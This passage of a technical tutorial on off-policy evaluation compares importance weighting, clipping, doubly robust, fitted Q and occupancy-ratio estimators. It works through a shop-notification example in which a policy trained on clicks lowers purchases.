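Suppose a log of 500 records contains 300 for A, 140 for B and 60 for C, with exactly the expected click rates. IPS estimates 0.336 clicks per notification, well above the true 0.2825, only because ten more C notifications than expected went out. The weights add up to 588, and dividing the weighted clicks by 588 instead of 500 lowers the estimate to 0.286. The estimate is now a ratio of two random quantities, which makes it slightly biased, but Elvira and colleagues note that this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible next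 to the standard error.

Self-normalization removes most of the variance that comes from the logging policy's random choice of actions. This reduces the typical error for clicks with 500 records from 0.069 to 0.058, but barely changes the error for purchases, because the uncertainty there is about who buys.

Clipping limits the weights directly. One version replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026) analyses another, which raises every propensity below a threshold τ to τ. In the shop, a cap of 3 and a threshold of 0.3 have the same effect, because both reduce C's weight from 9 to 3 and leave the other weights unchanged. Clipping biases the estimate downwards whenever results can't be negative, and the bias doesn't shrink as the log grows. With a cap of 3, the estimate for clicks settles at 0.1025, below the old policy's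 0.135, although the target policy doubles clicks.

Aouali and Sakhi work out which policy each estimator would select given unlimited data. Clipping favours actions that the logging policy took often, even when they are worse. Exponential smoothing, which raises the propensity to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing by it, does the same. In the shop, a learner that maximised the clipped estimate of clicks would choose B instead of C. B is also the best notification for purchases, so the bias helps here. But clipping doesn't use purchase data, so the learner would still have avoided C if C had been the best for purchases.

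The log-sum-exponential estimator, which Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose, reduces the influence of large weighted results gradually:

V̂(π) = (1/λ) log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(λ wᵢYᵢ) ), with λ < 0.

When λ is close to zero, the estimate is almost the same as IPS. When λ is further below zero, a very large weighted result adds almost nothing to the sum, so one extreme record can't dominate the estimate. The variance is never higher than that of IPS if the weighted results have a finite second moment, but the estimate tends to be too low. This bias disappears if the analyst moves λ towards zero at a suitable rate as the log grows.

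Behnamnia and colleagues tried the operator on a simpler problem, estimating the average of a distribution whose extreme values make its variance infinite. The true average was 1. Over 10,000 repetitions with 1,000 draws each, the plain average had a mean squared error of 1.02, compared with 0.06 for the new estimator with λ = −0.1. The new estimator's bias stayed at about 0.16 however many draws they used.

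We can compare the four estimators on the shop's purchases, where the true value is 0.0235. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

| Estimator | Estimate from a very large log | Typical error, 500 records | Typical error, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.0235 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Self-normalized | 0.0235 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Weights capped at 3 | 0.0115 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
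| Log-sum-exponential, λ = −0.1 | 0.0173 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

With 500 records, both estimators that limit large values are more accurate than IPS. With 10,000, they are less accurate, because their bias remains after most of the variance has gone. The cap and λ should therefore depend on the size of the log. Robust methods make most sense when extreme values come from recording errors or badly estimated propensities. In the shop, the target policy sends notification C nine times in ten, and the records with a weight of 9 are the only evidence about C. Reducing their influence means learning less about C.

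### When the logging policy never takes an action

Suppose the old policy had never sent C, and had sent A two times in three and B one time in three. For the same target policy, the weights are now 0.075 for A and 0.15 for B. The IPS estimate is 0.0055 purchases, while the true value is 0.0235. With 10,000 records the margin of error is about 0.0005, and more records would shrink it without correcting the estimate.

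The missing part is exactly C's contribution, 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* proves that, in general, the bias equals minus the expected result from the actions that the logging policy never takes. IPS in effect assumes that these actions yield zero. If results are purchases, zero is pessimistic. If results are losses written as negative numbers, zero is the best possible result, and a learner will tend to choose actions that have no data. In the paper's example, where results lie between −1 and 0, a policy with a true value of −0.7 that gives 60% of its probability to actions missing from the log can look as good as one with a true value of −0.1, even with unlimited data.

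When C is missing from the log, self-normalization instead assumes, in effect, that the target policy never sends C and sends A and B half the time each. Its estimate of 0.055 purchases would be correct for such a policy, and is slightly above the old policy's 0.053. The manager would read this as a small gain, even though sending C would cut sales by more than half.

The usual diagnostics don't help either. The effective sample size, computed from the weights in this log, is 89% of the records, far better than the 12.3% when the log included C. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the variance of IPS can fall in such cases because actions that never occur add no randomness to the estimate. In a simulation by Saito and Joachims with 1,000 actions, the total error of IPS even fell as they removed more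 actions from the log, because the variance shrank by more than the squared bias grew.

Checking the average weight is simple and does work. The average should be close to 1, but without C it is 0.1 because the log covers only a tenth of the target policy's choices. The check is less precise when the log is small. It also can't distinguish an action the logging policy never takes from one so rare that it hasn't appeared, though the consequence for this log is the same.

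*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* compares three ways to train a policy when the log lacks some actions. Engineers can forbid actions that the old policy never took, which rules out any improvement from new ones. They can fill the gaps with predictions from a model, which are only as good as the model. Or they can allow only policies that rarely choose actions outside the log, which worked particularly well in the paper's experiments. Engineers who control the logging policy can prevent gaps by giving every action some probability. Logging with a learning algorithm tends to cause gaps, because the algorithm gradually stops trying actions it considers poor. Kato and colleagues warn that the variance of later evaluations grows without limit for the algorithms that settle fastest on the best action.

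### Large sets of actions

The weights can become very large even if a service gives every item in a large catalogue some chance of appearing. If the logging policy chooses evenly among *K* actions and the target policy always picks the same one, a record matches the target policy's choice with probability 1/K and then has weight K. The chi-squared divergence is therefore K − 1, and the effective sample size of n records is n/K. With 5,000 actions, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of two. If the service logs only its most popular items, it avoids the large weights, but the missing actions bias the estimate.

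When Saito and Joachims raised the number of actions from 10 to 5,000 in a simulated log fixed at 10,000 records, the variance and mean squared error of IPS grew more than 300-fold. They also cite a result that no estimator can beat IPS by more than a constant factor in the worst case unless it uses further structure.

Their method finds this structure in similarities between actions. It groups films by genre, say, or describes them by several features, and weights each record by how much more often the target policy chooses that kind of film:

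w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀),

where *e* is the group or the list of features. The logging policy then needs to have tried every kind of action but not every action. The estimate is unbiased if the action has no effect on the result beyond what *e* captures. This condition has the same form as surrogacy, with a description of the action in the place of the proxy, and it can fail in the same way.

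Suppose an analyst in the shop example decides that B and C are both teasers and groups them. The old policy sends a teaser 40% of the time and the target policy 95%, so the largest weight falls from 9 to 2.4 and the effective share of the sample rises from 12.3% to 44%. This makes the estimate much more stable. But the average teaser in the log leads to 0.05 purchases, mostly because of B, and the grouped estimate for the target policy is 0.050. This equals the old policy's value, so the estimate no longer shows any of the loss from switching to the target policy.

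Saito and Joachims show that this bias depends on how much the results of actions in a group differ, how well the group identifies the action, and how differently the two policies choose within the group. In the shop, the policies' choices within the group differ sharply, since the old policy's teasers are mostly B and the target policy's are almost all C. A policy trained hard on a proxy is likely to cause this problem because it will choose whichever action in each group raises the proxy most.

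Grouping works well when the within-group differences are small. In the simulation with 5,000 actions, its mean squared error was one-twelfth that of IPS. With 20 features, the error was lowest when the estimator ignored four of them, even though this violated the condition for being unbiased. On logs from a fashion retailer with 240 actions, grouping beat IPS in about 80% of runs when an automatic procedure chose the features, and did about as well as IPS when all the features were used. If no descriptions of the actions exist, *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes them from inside a model trained to predict results.

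The right number of groups depends on the data. Wang and colleagues used 80 actions from the same retailer and removed 40 from the log to imitate newly added products. They grouped each new product with similar old ones and combined the weights with a model of the results. With 20 groups, the mean squared error was 44% lower than with 5 and 25% lower than with 40. Groups that were too broad mixed unlike products, while with 40 groups each new product's estimate relied on the results of its single nearest neighbour. The retailer's logs recorded clicks, so these experiments measure how well grouping estimates a proxy.

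## What does a model of the outcome add?

Weighting learns about notification C only from the customers who received it, and it counts each of them nine times. The direct method uses no weights. An analyst fits a model that predicts the result of any action in any situation, then averages its predictions using the target policy's probabilities:

V̂_DM(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) q̂(Xᵢ, a),

where q̂ is the model's prediction of the average result *q*. No heavily weighted record can dominate this estimate, so its variance is usually much lower than that of IPS. Its bias is the model's average error on the actions that the target policy takes.

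In the shop, the simplest model is a table with one purchase rate per notification, and on average it gives the right answer, 0.0235. This works because all customers are in the same situation, so the log contains many records of each notification. A real log may describe customers by dozens of characteristics, and most combinations then occur once or never. The analyst has to assume something about how results vary between combinations. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, consider this the more common case in practice.

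Suppose the shop's model misses the differences between notifications and predicts 0.05 purchases for each. The direct method then returns 0.05 for the target policy, the same as the old policy's value, so the manager sees no loss.

### Why accuracy on the log is not enough

The average purchase rate in the log is 0.05, so this model's errors average to zero there. On new records from the old policy, its mean squared error would be 0.0475, compared with 0.0474 for a perfect model, a difference of a quarter of one percent that few analysts would worry about. But the model overestimates C by 0.03, and C makes up a tenth of the log but nine tenths of the target policy's choices, so the estimate for the target policy is too high by 0.0265.

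*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that the analyst fits the model without reference to the target policy, so the model may be accurate mainly for actions that policy seldom takes. Optimization makes this worse because it favours overestimated actions, and predictions are least reliable for actions with few records.

The analyst can instead give each record its importance weight when fitting the model. In the shop, the best constant prediction is then 0.0235 on average. But that prediction is a weighted average of the results, which is exactly the self-normalized estimate, so its variance is large again.

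### Correcting the model with weighted errors

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) q̂(Xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − q̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ].

With 10,000 typical records, the model that always predicts 0.05 forecasts 500 purchases under the target policy. Among the logged customers, it predicts 300 purchases after A, which is correct, 150 after B, where there were 180, and 50 after C, where there were 20. The 30 extra purchases after B each have a weight of one sixth, so they add 5 to the forecast. The 30 missing purchases after C each have a weight of 9, so they subtract 270. The corrected total is 500 + 5 − 270 = 235, or 0.0235 per customer.

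To find the bias in general, let π̂₀ be the propensity the analyst uses, which may differ from the true π₀. In a given situation, the expected value of one record's contribution is

Σₐ π q̂ + Σₐ π₀ (π/π̂₀)(q − q̂) = Σₐ π q + Σₐ π (1 − π₀/π̂₀)(q̂ − q).

The first term on the right is what we want, so the bias is

E[ Σₐ π(a | X) (1 − π₀/π̂₀)(q̂ − q) ].

Each term in the bias multiplies an error in the propensity by an error in the model, so the bias is zero if either the propensities or the model is right. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) that it is also zero if the propensities are right for some actions and the model is right for all the others.

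Suppose a software fault recorded C's propensity as 0.2 instead of 0.1. C's weight falls to 4.5, so the correction for C is half as large as it should be. The doubly robust estimate becomes 0.037, which is too high by 0.0135. The direct method's estimate of 0.05 is further off, but IPS with the same fault gives 0.0145, which is too low by only 0.009. When the outcome model and the propensities are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be less accurate than one of the two methods alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tested the same property in a simulated programme of family visits with repeated decisions.

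In this 2026 survey, the bias was statistically indistinguishable from zero when only the propensities or only the outcome model was wrong, but five standard errors from zero when both were wrong.

If engineers record the propensities correctly, the estimate is unbiased even when the outcome model is poor, so they don't need the second protection. But Dudík, Erhan and colleagues caution that perfect propensities are rare in complex systems such as web search and advertising.

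The correction also needs records of the action. If the old policy had never sent C, nothing would correct the model's prediction for C, and the estimate would be about 0.05. The doubly robust estimator uses the model's prediction for a missing action, whereas IPS counts it as zero.

Estimators can agree because of algebra alone, so agreement between them is not always reassuring. Suppose the shop uses the observed share of each notification as its propensity. The correction then subtracts the model's prediction for each notification exactly as often as the first term added it, so the predictions cancel and the doubly robust estimate equals the weighted one whatever the model predicts. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) show the consequences in *JUBILEE*, a simulation of debt collection. When hidden factors influenced who received which treatment, several table-based estimators agreed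 closely, but all of them underestimated one policy by about a fifth.

### Why the standard error hardly moves

The variance of the doubly robust estimate, multiplied by *n*, has the same three parts as that of IPS, except that the model's error replaces the full result in the last one:

E[ w²σ²(X, A) ] + Var( E[ w q(X, A) | X ] ) + E[ Var( w (q − q̂) | X ) ].

A better model shrinks only the third part. For purchases in the shop, the first part is 0.159, and the third is 0.003 even without a model.

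| Model's prediction | Direct method | Doubly robust, on average | Doubly robust standard error, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every notification (same as IPS) | 0 | 0.0235 | 0.00403 |
| 0.05 for every notification | 0.05 | 0.0235 | 0.00407 |
| The true rates | 0.0235 | 0.0235 | 0.00399 |

The model that predicts 0.05 makes the estimate slightly noisier than using no model, which is equivalent to predicting zero. Its prediction is off from C's rate by 0.03, while zero is off by only 0.02. Even the perfect model lowers the standard error by only 1%. It correctly predicts that 2% of customers buy after C, but not which ones, and each purchase still enters the correction with a weight of 9.

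Kato and colleagues note that estimators of this type reach the efficiency bound, the lowest error that any estimator in a broad class can achieve with a large log. To reduce the error further, the shop needs more records of C or stronger assumptions rather than a better formula.

A model of the outcome helps more when outcomes are less random. For clicks, a perfect model would reduce the standard error with 10,000 records from 0.0153 to 0.0130, but self-normalization achieves almost the same reduction without a model. Many published tests use classification data, where each label is an action and the outcome is 1 if the chosen label is correct. The item and the chosen label therefore determine the outcome, which favours the doubly robust estimator. When Wang, Agarwal and Dudík replaced half of the outcomes with coin tosses, both IPS and the doubly robust estimator became more variable.

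### Using the model where weights are large

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík propose the SWITCH estimator, which avoids the largest weights but introduces some bias. The analyst sets a threshold τ, uses IPS or the doubly robust estimator for actions with weights up to τ, and uses the model alone for the rest. The bias is the model's error on those remaining actions, multiplied by how often the target policy takes them.

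With a threshold of 3, the shop would use the model for C. The estimate would be 0.0505 with a standard error of 0.0003, which looks very precise but misses the entire loss. SWITCH assumes that the model is good enough for the actions with the least data.

The choice of threshold therefore matters a lot. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík add the estimated variance to the largest squared bias the model could cause, and pick the threshold with the lowest total. If the shop knew only that no notification sells to more than 10% of customers, this cautious rule would stop using the model for C once the log had about 20 records. MAGIC, an earlier method that blends several thresholds, uses a more optimistic estimate of the bias, and in their tests it tended to revert to the direct method.

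Shrinkage reduces large weights instead of switching them off. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive two versions by minimizing upper bounds on the mean squared error. If they assume only that results and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the best weight is min(λ, w), which is ordinary clipping. If they also use the model's measured accuracy, the best weight is

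λw / (w² + λ).

This formula leaves small weights almost unchanged but pushes very large ones towards zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the model for those records. With λ = 81, C's weight falls from 9 to 4.5. This has the same effect as the software fault, and the estimate is again 0.037. With 500 records, shrinkage still reduces the typical error slightly, from 0.018 to 0.016. With 10,000, it more than triples the error.

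Neither clipping nor the smoother formula is always better. Su and colleagues compared them in 108 test conditions, choosing λ in hindsight. With one of their fitted models, clipping was significantly better in 55 conditions and the smoother formula in 29. Without a model, the smoother formula was better in 51 conditions and clipping in 21.

A model also changes the direction of the error. Capping the weights at 3 gave an IPS estimate of 0.0115, which was too low. With the model that predicts 0.05, the same cap gives 0.0415, which is too high, because the estimator applies the model's prediction to whatever weight the cap removes.

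### When the model has learned from the proxy

An analyst with data on few purchases may build the outcome model on clicks. In the shop, that model is the same as the surrogate index, so the direct method gives the same wrong forecast of 0.105 for the target policy.

If the log records purchases and the analyst keeps the full weights, the doubly robust correction still brings the estimate back to 0.0235 on average. Capping the weights at 3 gives 0.078 instead, and SWITCH gives 0.1055. The policy actually halves sales, but the manager would conclude from the capped estimate that it increases them by half, and from the SWITCH estimate that it doubles them.

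This model is worse than the constant one because its errors are related to the policy's choices. Training on clicks led the policy to C, and a model based on clicks overestimates purchases most for C. The same error therefore leads the policy to choose C and makes that choice look good in the evaluation. An estimator that relies on the model where weights are large will rely on it most for the actions that training has made more common.

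Double robustness doesn't protect against errors in the step from proxy to outcome either. If the log contains only clicks, a doubly robust estimate can correct a bad model of clicks and arrive at 0.2825, but it can't correct the conversion rate without data on purchases. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to human preferences between two answers. The estimate converges to the true preference rate if either the preference model or the probabilities of the policy that wrote the answers are right, but it is still an estimate of the recorded preference.

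### Separate records and separate measurements

The bias formula assumes that the analyst fitted the model on records outside the evaluation log. If a very flexible model is instead fitted on the log and memorises every result, its errors there are all zero. The correction is then zero too, and the doubly robust estimate equals the direct method's, however bad the model's predictions are for actions that customers did not receive. Less extreme overfitting removes part of the correction. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) warns that overfitting can easily happen without the analyst noticing.

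Cross-fitting avoids the problem without wasting data. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts, fits the model on four, and calculates the corrected estimate on the fifth. She repeats this until each part has been used once for evaluation, then averages the results. In simulations described in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), estimators with a doubly robust correction often gave unreliable inferences without cross-fitting, while cross-fitting did little for estimators without such a correction.

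The policy needs separate records too. To train policies, Su and colleagues used one part of the log to fit the outcome model, another to learn the policy and a third to choose settings. They kept fully labelled data for the final test.

Splitting the log removes only errors that differ by chance between its parts. If both halves of the shop's log have 0.37 purchases per click, a model fitted on one half will overestimate C just as much on the other. To find that error, the shop needs a measurement that doesn't depend on clicks, such as purchases from its payment system, matched to the notification each customer received. Even a small sample helps if it includes enough customers who received C.

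Predictions can also come from annotation, in which people or a separate model judge what would have happened under a different action. Prado and colleagues include estimators that use annotations, which they draw from their simulator. But in a table-based estimator that uses observed shares as propensities, annotations can cancel out of the estimate, just as any other prediction does. An analyst who pays for annotations should check that changing them changes the estimate.

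## Why do long sequences of decisions make the estimate harder?

So far, we have treated each notification in the shop's log as a separate decision. But a real shop writes to the same customer day after day, and someone who has opened ten teasing headlines without finding anything to buy will probably trust the eleventh less. Doctors adjust doses every few hours, and a language model's answer is a sequence of hundreds of word choices. In all these cases, each action changes the situation the policy faces next.

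Reinforcement learning describes such problems with states. The state *s*ₜ is everything recorded about the situation at step *t*. The policy chooses action *a*ₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ), a reward *r*ₜ follows, and the next state occurs with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The reward can be a click or a purchase, depending on which value we want. The number of steps is the horizon, *H*, and one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The policy's value is its average total reward,

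V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H ].

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a purchase 100 steps from now counts for 37% of a purchase now. If γ is below 1, the total discounted reward stays finite even when the process never ends, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as an effective horizon, here 100 steps.

### The weight of a whole trajectory

The probability of a trajectory under a policy is the probability of its first state, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. When we divide the target policy's figure by the logging policy's, everything about the environment cancels, and only the policies remain:

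ρ₁:H = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H, where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ).

An analyst can therefore weight each trajectory's total reward by this product without knowing how customers respond. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as with a single decision, as long as overlap and unconfoundedness hold at every step.

The variance, however, grows with the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the average squared product of the weights is the product of their average squares. An average squared weight of 1.1 per step represents a small change of policy. The shop would have about this figure if it sent C 19% of the time instead of 10%, and A 51% instead of 60%.

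| Steps | Average squared weight | Effective share of the sample | Effective trajectories out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 91% | 9,091 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 39% | 3,855 |
| 50 | 117 | 0.85% | 85 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 0.007% | 0.7 |

The two policies differ little on any one day, but over 100 days they produce different kinds of history. After 100 notifications, a typical customer in the log has received about ten Cs, while a typical customer under the new policy would have received 19. Only about 46 of 10,000 logged customers received 19 or more. A customer with the log's typical mix (60 As, 30 Bs and 10 Cs) has a weight of 0.036, and one with the new policy's typical mix has a weight of 50. For the shop's actual target policy, the average squared weight is 8.11 for one step and about 35,000 for five. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this exponential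 growth the "curse of horizon".

Some of the product is unnecessary. A purchase on day 3 can't depend on the notification of day 40, and given everything up to day 3, the later weights average to 1. Per-decision weighting therefore gives each reward only the weights up to its own step:

V̂ = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ₁:ₜ rₜ, averaged over trajectories.

If the average squared ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own step lowers the average squared weight on a reward from 13,781 to 1,516. Discounting can stop the growth, but only if γ² × 1.1 is below 1, which requires γ below about 0.95. Dividing by the average weight at each step, as in self-normalization, also helps. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, report that this version is considered the most practical of the purely weighted estimators.

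Per-decision weighting tends to improve estimates of proxies more than estimates of outcomes. Clicks arrive at every step, and the weights on early clicks multiply only a few probability ratios. An outcome such as whether a customer still has an account after a year arrives once, at the end, and its weight multiplies the ratios from every decision. The same log may give a usable estimate of the gain in the proxy but almost no information about the outcome.

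### What the product protects against

Multiplying the weights accounts for the effect of earlier decisions on later outcomes. Suppose the shop sends two notifications on consecutive days, and receiving C on the first day halves a customer's chance of buying on the second. Under the target policy, nine customers in ten receive C on the first day, so second-day purchases are 0.0235 × 0.55 = 0.0129 per customer. Using the product of both days' weights gives this answer on average.

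An analyst who weights second-day purchases only by the second day's probabilities gets 0.0235 × 0.95 = 0.0223, which is too high by nearly three quarters because only one logged customer in ten received C the day before. Her estimate would be correct if the state included the previous day's notification and she corrected for how often each policy reaches each state.

Methods that avoid multiplying the weights usually rely on the Markov assumption that the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. This is a serious assumption for a policy trained on a proxy. A policy trained on clicks, for example, can slowly erode customers' trust, which few shops record. Multiplying the weights doesn't require this assumption, but after two days it reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 customers to 152.

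### Sequential doubly robust estimation

Jiang and Li start from the observation that we can calculate the per-decision estimate backwards. Write Gₜ for the estimate of everything from step *t* onwards, with G_{H+1} = 0. Then

Gₜ = ρₜ (rₜ + γGₜ₊₁).

Each step now looks like a single decision whose result is rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, so the doubly robust correction for single decisions applies at every step. The model it needs is the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the average total reward from state *s* onwards if the system takes action *a* now and follows the target policy afterwards. With a fitted version Q̂, and V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q̂(s, a), the recursion becomes

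Gₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ (rₜ + γGₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

The average of G₁ over trajectories is unbiased for any Q̂, as long as the propensities are correct and the analyst fitted Q̂ on separate data. Setting Q̂ to zero reduces the estimator to per-decision weighting.

This estimator makes no assumption in place of the product. It keeps the product and tries to multiply it by smaller numbers. As with single decisions, a good model removes only the variance that comes from the logging policy's random choice of actions. Jiang and Li prove that the rest can't be removed without further assumptions. They treat the entire history as the state, so that nothing relies on the Markov assumption, and let the reward arrive at the end. The variance of any unbiased estimate from one trajectory is then at least

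Σₜ E[ ρ²₁:ₜ₋₁ · Var(V(sₜ) | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ],

where V(sₜ) is the expected reward still to come, *t* runs from 1 to H + 1 and, at *t* = 1, the weight is 1. The doubly robust estimator with a perfect Q-function reaches this bound. The squared products are still there, multiplied by how much chance decides at each step. If chance plays a real part throughout, the exponential growth stays.

Their experiments are consistent with this. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem with 100 steps and no randomness in how the car moves, the doubly robust estimator had a lower error than both weighted estimators in all four comparisons, even though it used part of its data to fit the model. In a sailing problem where chance affects each move, self-normalized weighting did as well as the doubly robust estimator in two of the four comparisons.

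Jiang and Li also used the estimates to decide when to replace a random policy in Mountain Car. They accepted a candidate only if its estimated value minus a multiple of the standard error exceeded the old policy's value. With the doubly robust estimator, they could accept good candidates that differed a lot from the old policy, which they could not do with plain weighting. When they deliberately trained bad candidates, the doubly robust estimator was about as safe as plain weighting.

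### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation drops the weights. It relies on the Bellman equation, which connects the value of an action to the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) | s, a ].

The analyst starts with a guess for Q̂, often zero, and calculates the right-hand side for every recorded step, using the recorded reward and next state and the target policy's probabilities. She then fits a regression that predicts these numbers from the state and action. The fitted function becomes the new guess, and she repeats both steps. With a fixed horizon, she works backwards from the last step and fits one regression per step. Finally, she averages Q̂ over starting states and the target policy's first actions.

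The regression must now generalize from the logged states and actions to those that the target policy prefers. Realizability, the condition that the chosen class of functions contains the true Q-function, isn't enough, because each round fits numbers calculated from the previous round's function, which is slightly wrong. The standard guarantees therefore require Bellman completeness, which means that for every function in the class, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation calculated from it is also in the class. A table with one entry for every state and action satisfies this automatically. A larger class isn't always closer to completeness, because it must also contain the right-hand side calculated from each added function.

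*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) gives a small example of how errors can grow without completeness. The example has six upper states, one lower state, and a single feature equal to 0.1 in the upper states and 1 in the lower one. Each state's true value equals its feature, so the correct coefficient is 1. The target policy usually moves from an upper state to the lower one. If the estimate of the lower state's value is slightly too high, the calculated targets for the upper states are too high by nearly as much, and because the feature there is ten times smaller, the coefficient has to rise much further to fit them. Each round multiplies the error by 2.1, so an initial error of 0.01 reaches about 17 after ten rounds, and more data would not help.

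Such a failure is hard to detect with held-out records because the squared gap between the two sides of the equation, when measured on single records, includes a variance that differs between candidate functions (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026, *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*).

### Weighting by how often a policy visits each state

The occupancy measure of a policy, which some training methods also use to keep a new policy close to an old one, is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on each pair of state and action:

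d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

A policy's value is its average reward under this measure, divided by 1 − γ. We can thus treat the log as a collection of individual steps and weight each one by a single ratio instead of a product of ratios over the sequence. This occupancy ratio, ω(s, a), is the target policy's occupancy of the state-action pair divided by the pair's frequency in the log.

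Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with states arranged in a circle. If the logging policy moves clockwise 60% of the time and the target policy moves counterclockwise 60% of the time, the average squared trajectory weight over 100 steps is about 5 million. But both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the occupancy ratio equals the one-step weight, which is either 0.67 or 1.5. Its average square is 1.17 however long the process runs.

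Nobody knows the ratio in advance, so it has to come from a condition that the true occupancy satisfies. The time a policy spends in a state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere:

d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ d_π(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states. With many possible states, a log rarely contains two records that arrive at the same one, so analysts can't check the balance state by state. They check weighted averages instead. For any test function *f*, the true ratio satisfies

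E_log[ ω(s, a) ( f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′) ) ] = (1 − γ) E_start[ f(s, a) ],

where s′ is the recorded next state and the target policy supplies a′ and the starting actions. The analyst looks for the weight function whose largest violation, over a whole class of test functions, is as small as possible. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio for states and multiply it by the one-step weight for the action, which requires the propensities. DualDICE, the first of a family of methods named after "distribution correction estimation", estimates the ratio for state and action together and needs no propensities. GenDICE and GradientDICE extend the idea to long-run averages without discounting.

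These methods avoid the product, but they need the Markov assumption, a log that covers the states and actions the target policy reaches, and two classes of functions. The class of weights must contain the true ratio, and the class of test functions must be rich enough to distinguish the true ratio from wrong candidates. The test class is rich enough if it contains, up to scale, the imbalance that every candidate ratio would produce, which amounts to a completeness condition on this second class. Liu and colleagues show that if the analyst needs only the policy's value and not the ratio itself, it is enough for the test class to include the true value function.

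Occupancy ratios are practical for comparing a proxy with an outcome because they don't depend on the reward. The same weights can be used to estimate both clicks and purchases, whereas fitted Q evaluation needs a separate Q-function for each. However, an error in the ratios affects both estimates.

The analyst can also combine the ratio with a fitted Q-function:

(1 − γ) E_start[ Q̂(s, a) ] + E_log[ ω̂(s, a) ( r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a) ) ].

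This estimates the value multiplied by 1 − γ. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) develops an estimator of this type that is accurate if either the ratio or the value estimate is accurate. Both use the same states, so combining them does not protect against error if the records omit lost trust.

### When the data needed grows exponentially

One might hope that a good set of features and a varied log would be enough to escape the curse. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that they are not, under conditions that look generous:

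- For every policy and every step, the Q-function is exactly linear in *d* known features, φ(s, a). This is much stronger than realizability for the target policy alone.
- The feature vectors have length at most 1, and at every step the smallest eigenvalue of the log's average φφᵀ is 1/d, the largest value possible. In other words, the log varies equally in every direction of the feature space.

With one decision, ordinary regression has a squared error roughly proportional to d/n under these conditions. With *H* decisions, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate the value within a constant error with probability 0.9. The proof uses only two actions and about *dH* states, so the difficulty doesn't come from a huge state space.

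In the construction, every step has d/2 ordinary states that the log covers and one special state missing from it. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features for one action, divided by √(d/2). Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value is exactly √(d/2) times the average of the ordinary states' values for that action, and any error in that average grows by the same factor. The ordinary states lead to the special state one step later, so the error grows again at every step, doubling each time if there are eight features. Over 20 steps, the target policy's value is either 0 or 1 depending on whether the average reward in the last ordinary states is zero or about one millionth. Each of those rewards is randomly +1 or −1, so it takes on the order of a trillion of them to tell the two cases apart.

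The construction leaves the special state out of the log, so the usual overlap condition fails even though the features have perfect coverage. An evaluator who relies on a feature representation to fill gaps in the log is in a similar position. Wang and colleagues also prove an exponential bound for logs from a single policy, under a weaker form of the linearity condition.

They describe two ways to avoid this problem. One is Bellman completeness for the target policy, which, together with good feature coverage, reduces the amount of data required to a polynomial in the horizon, the number of features and the desired accuracy. The construction violates Bellman completeness because its rewards make the linear relation hold for the true values but not for slightly wrong ones.

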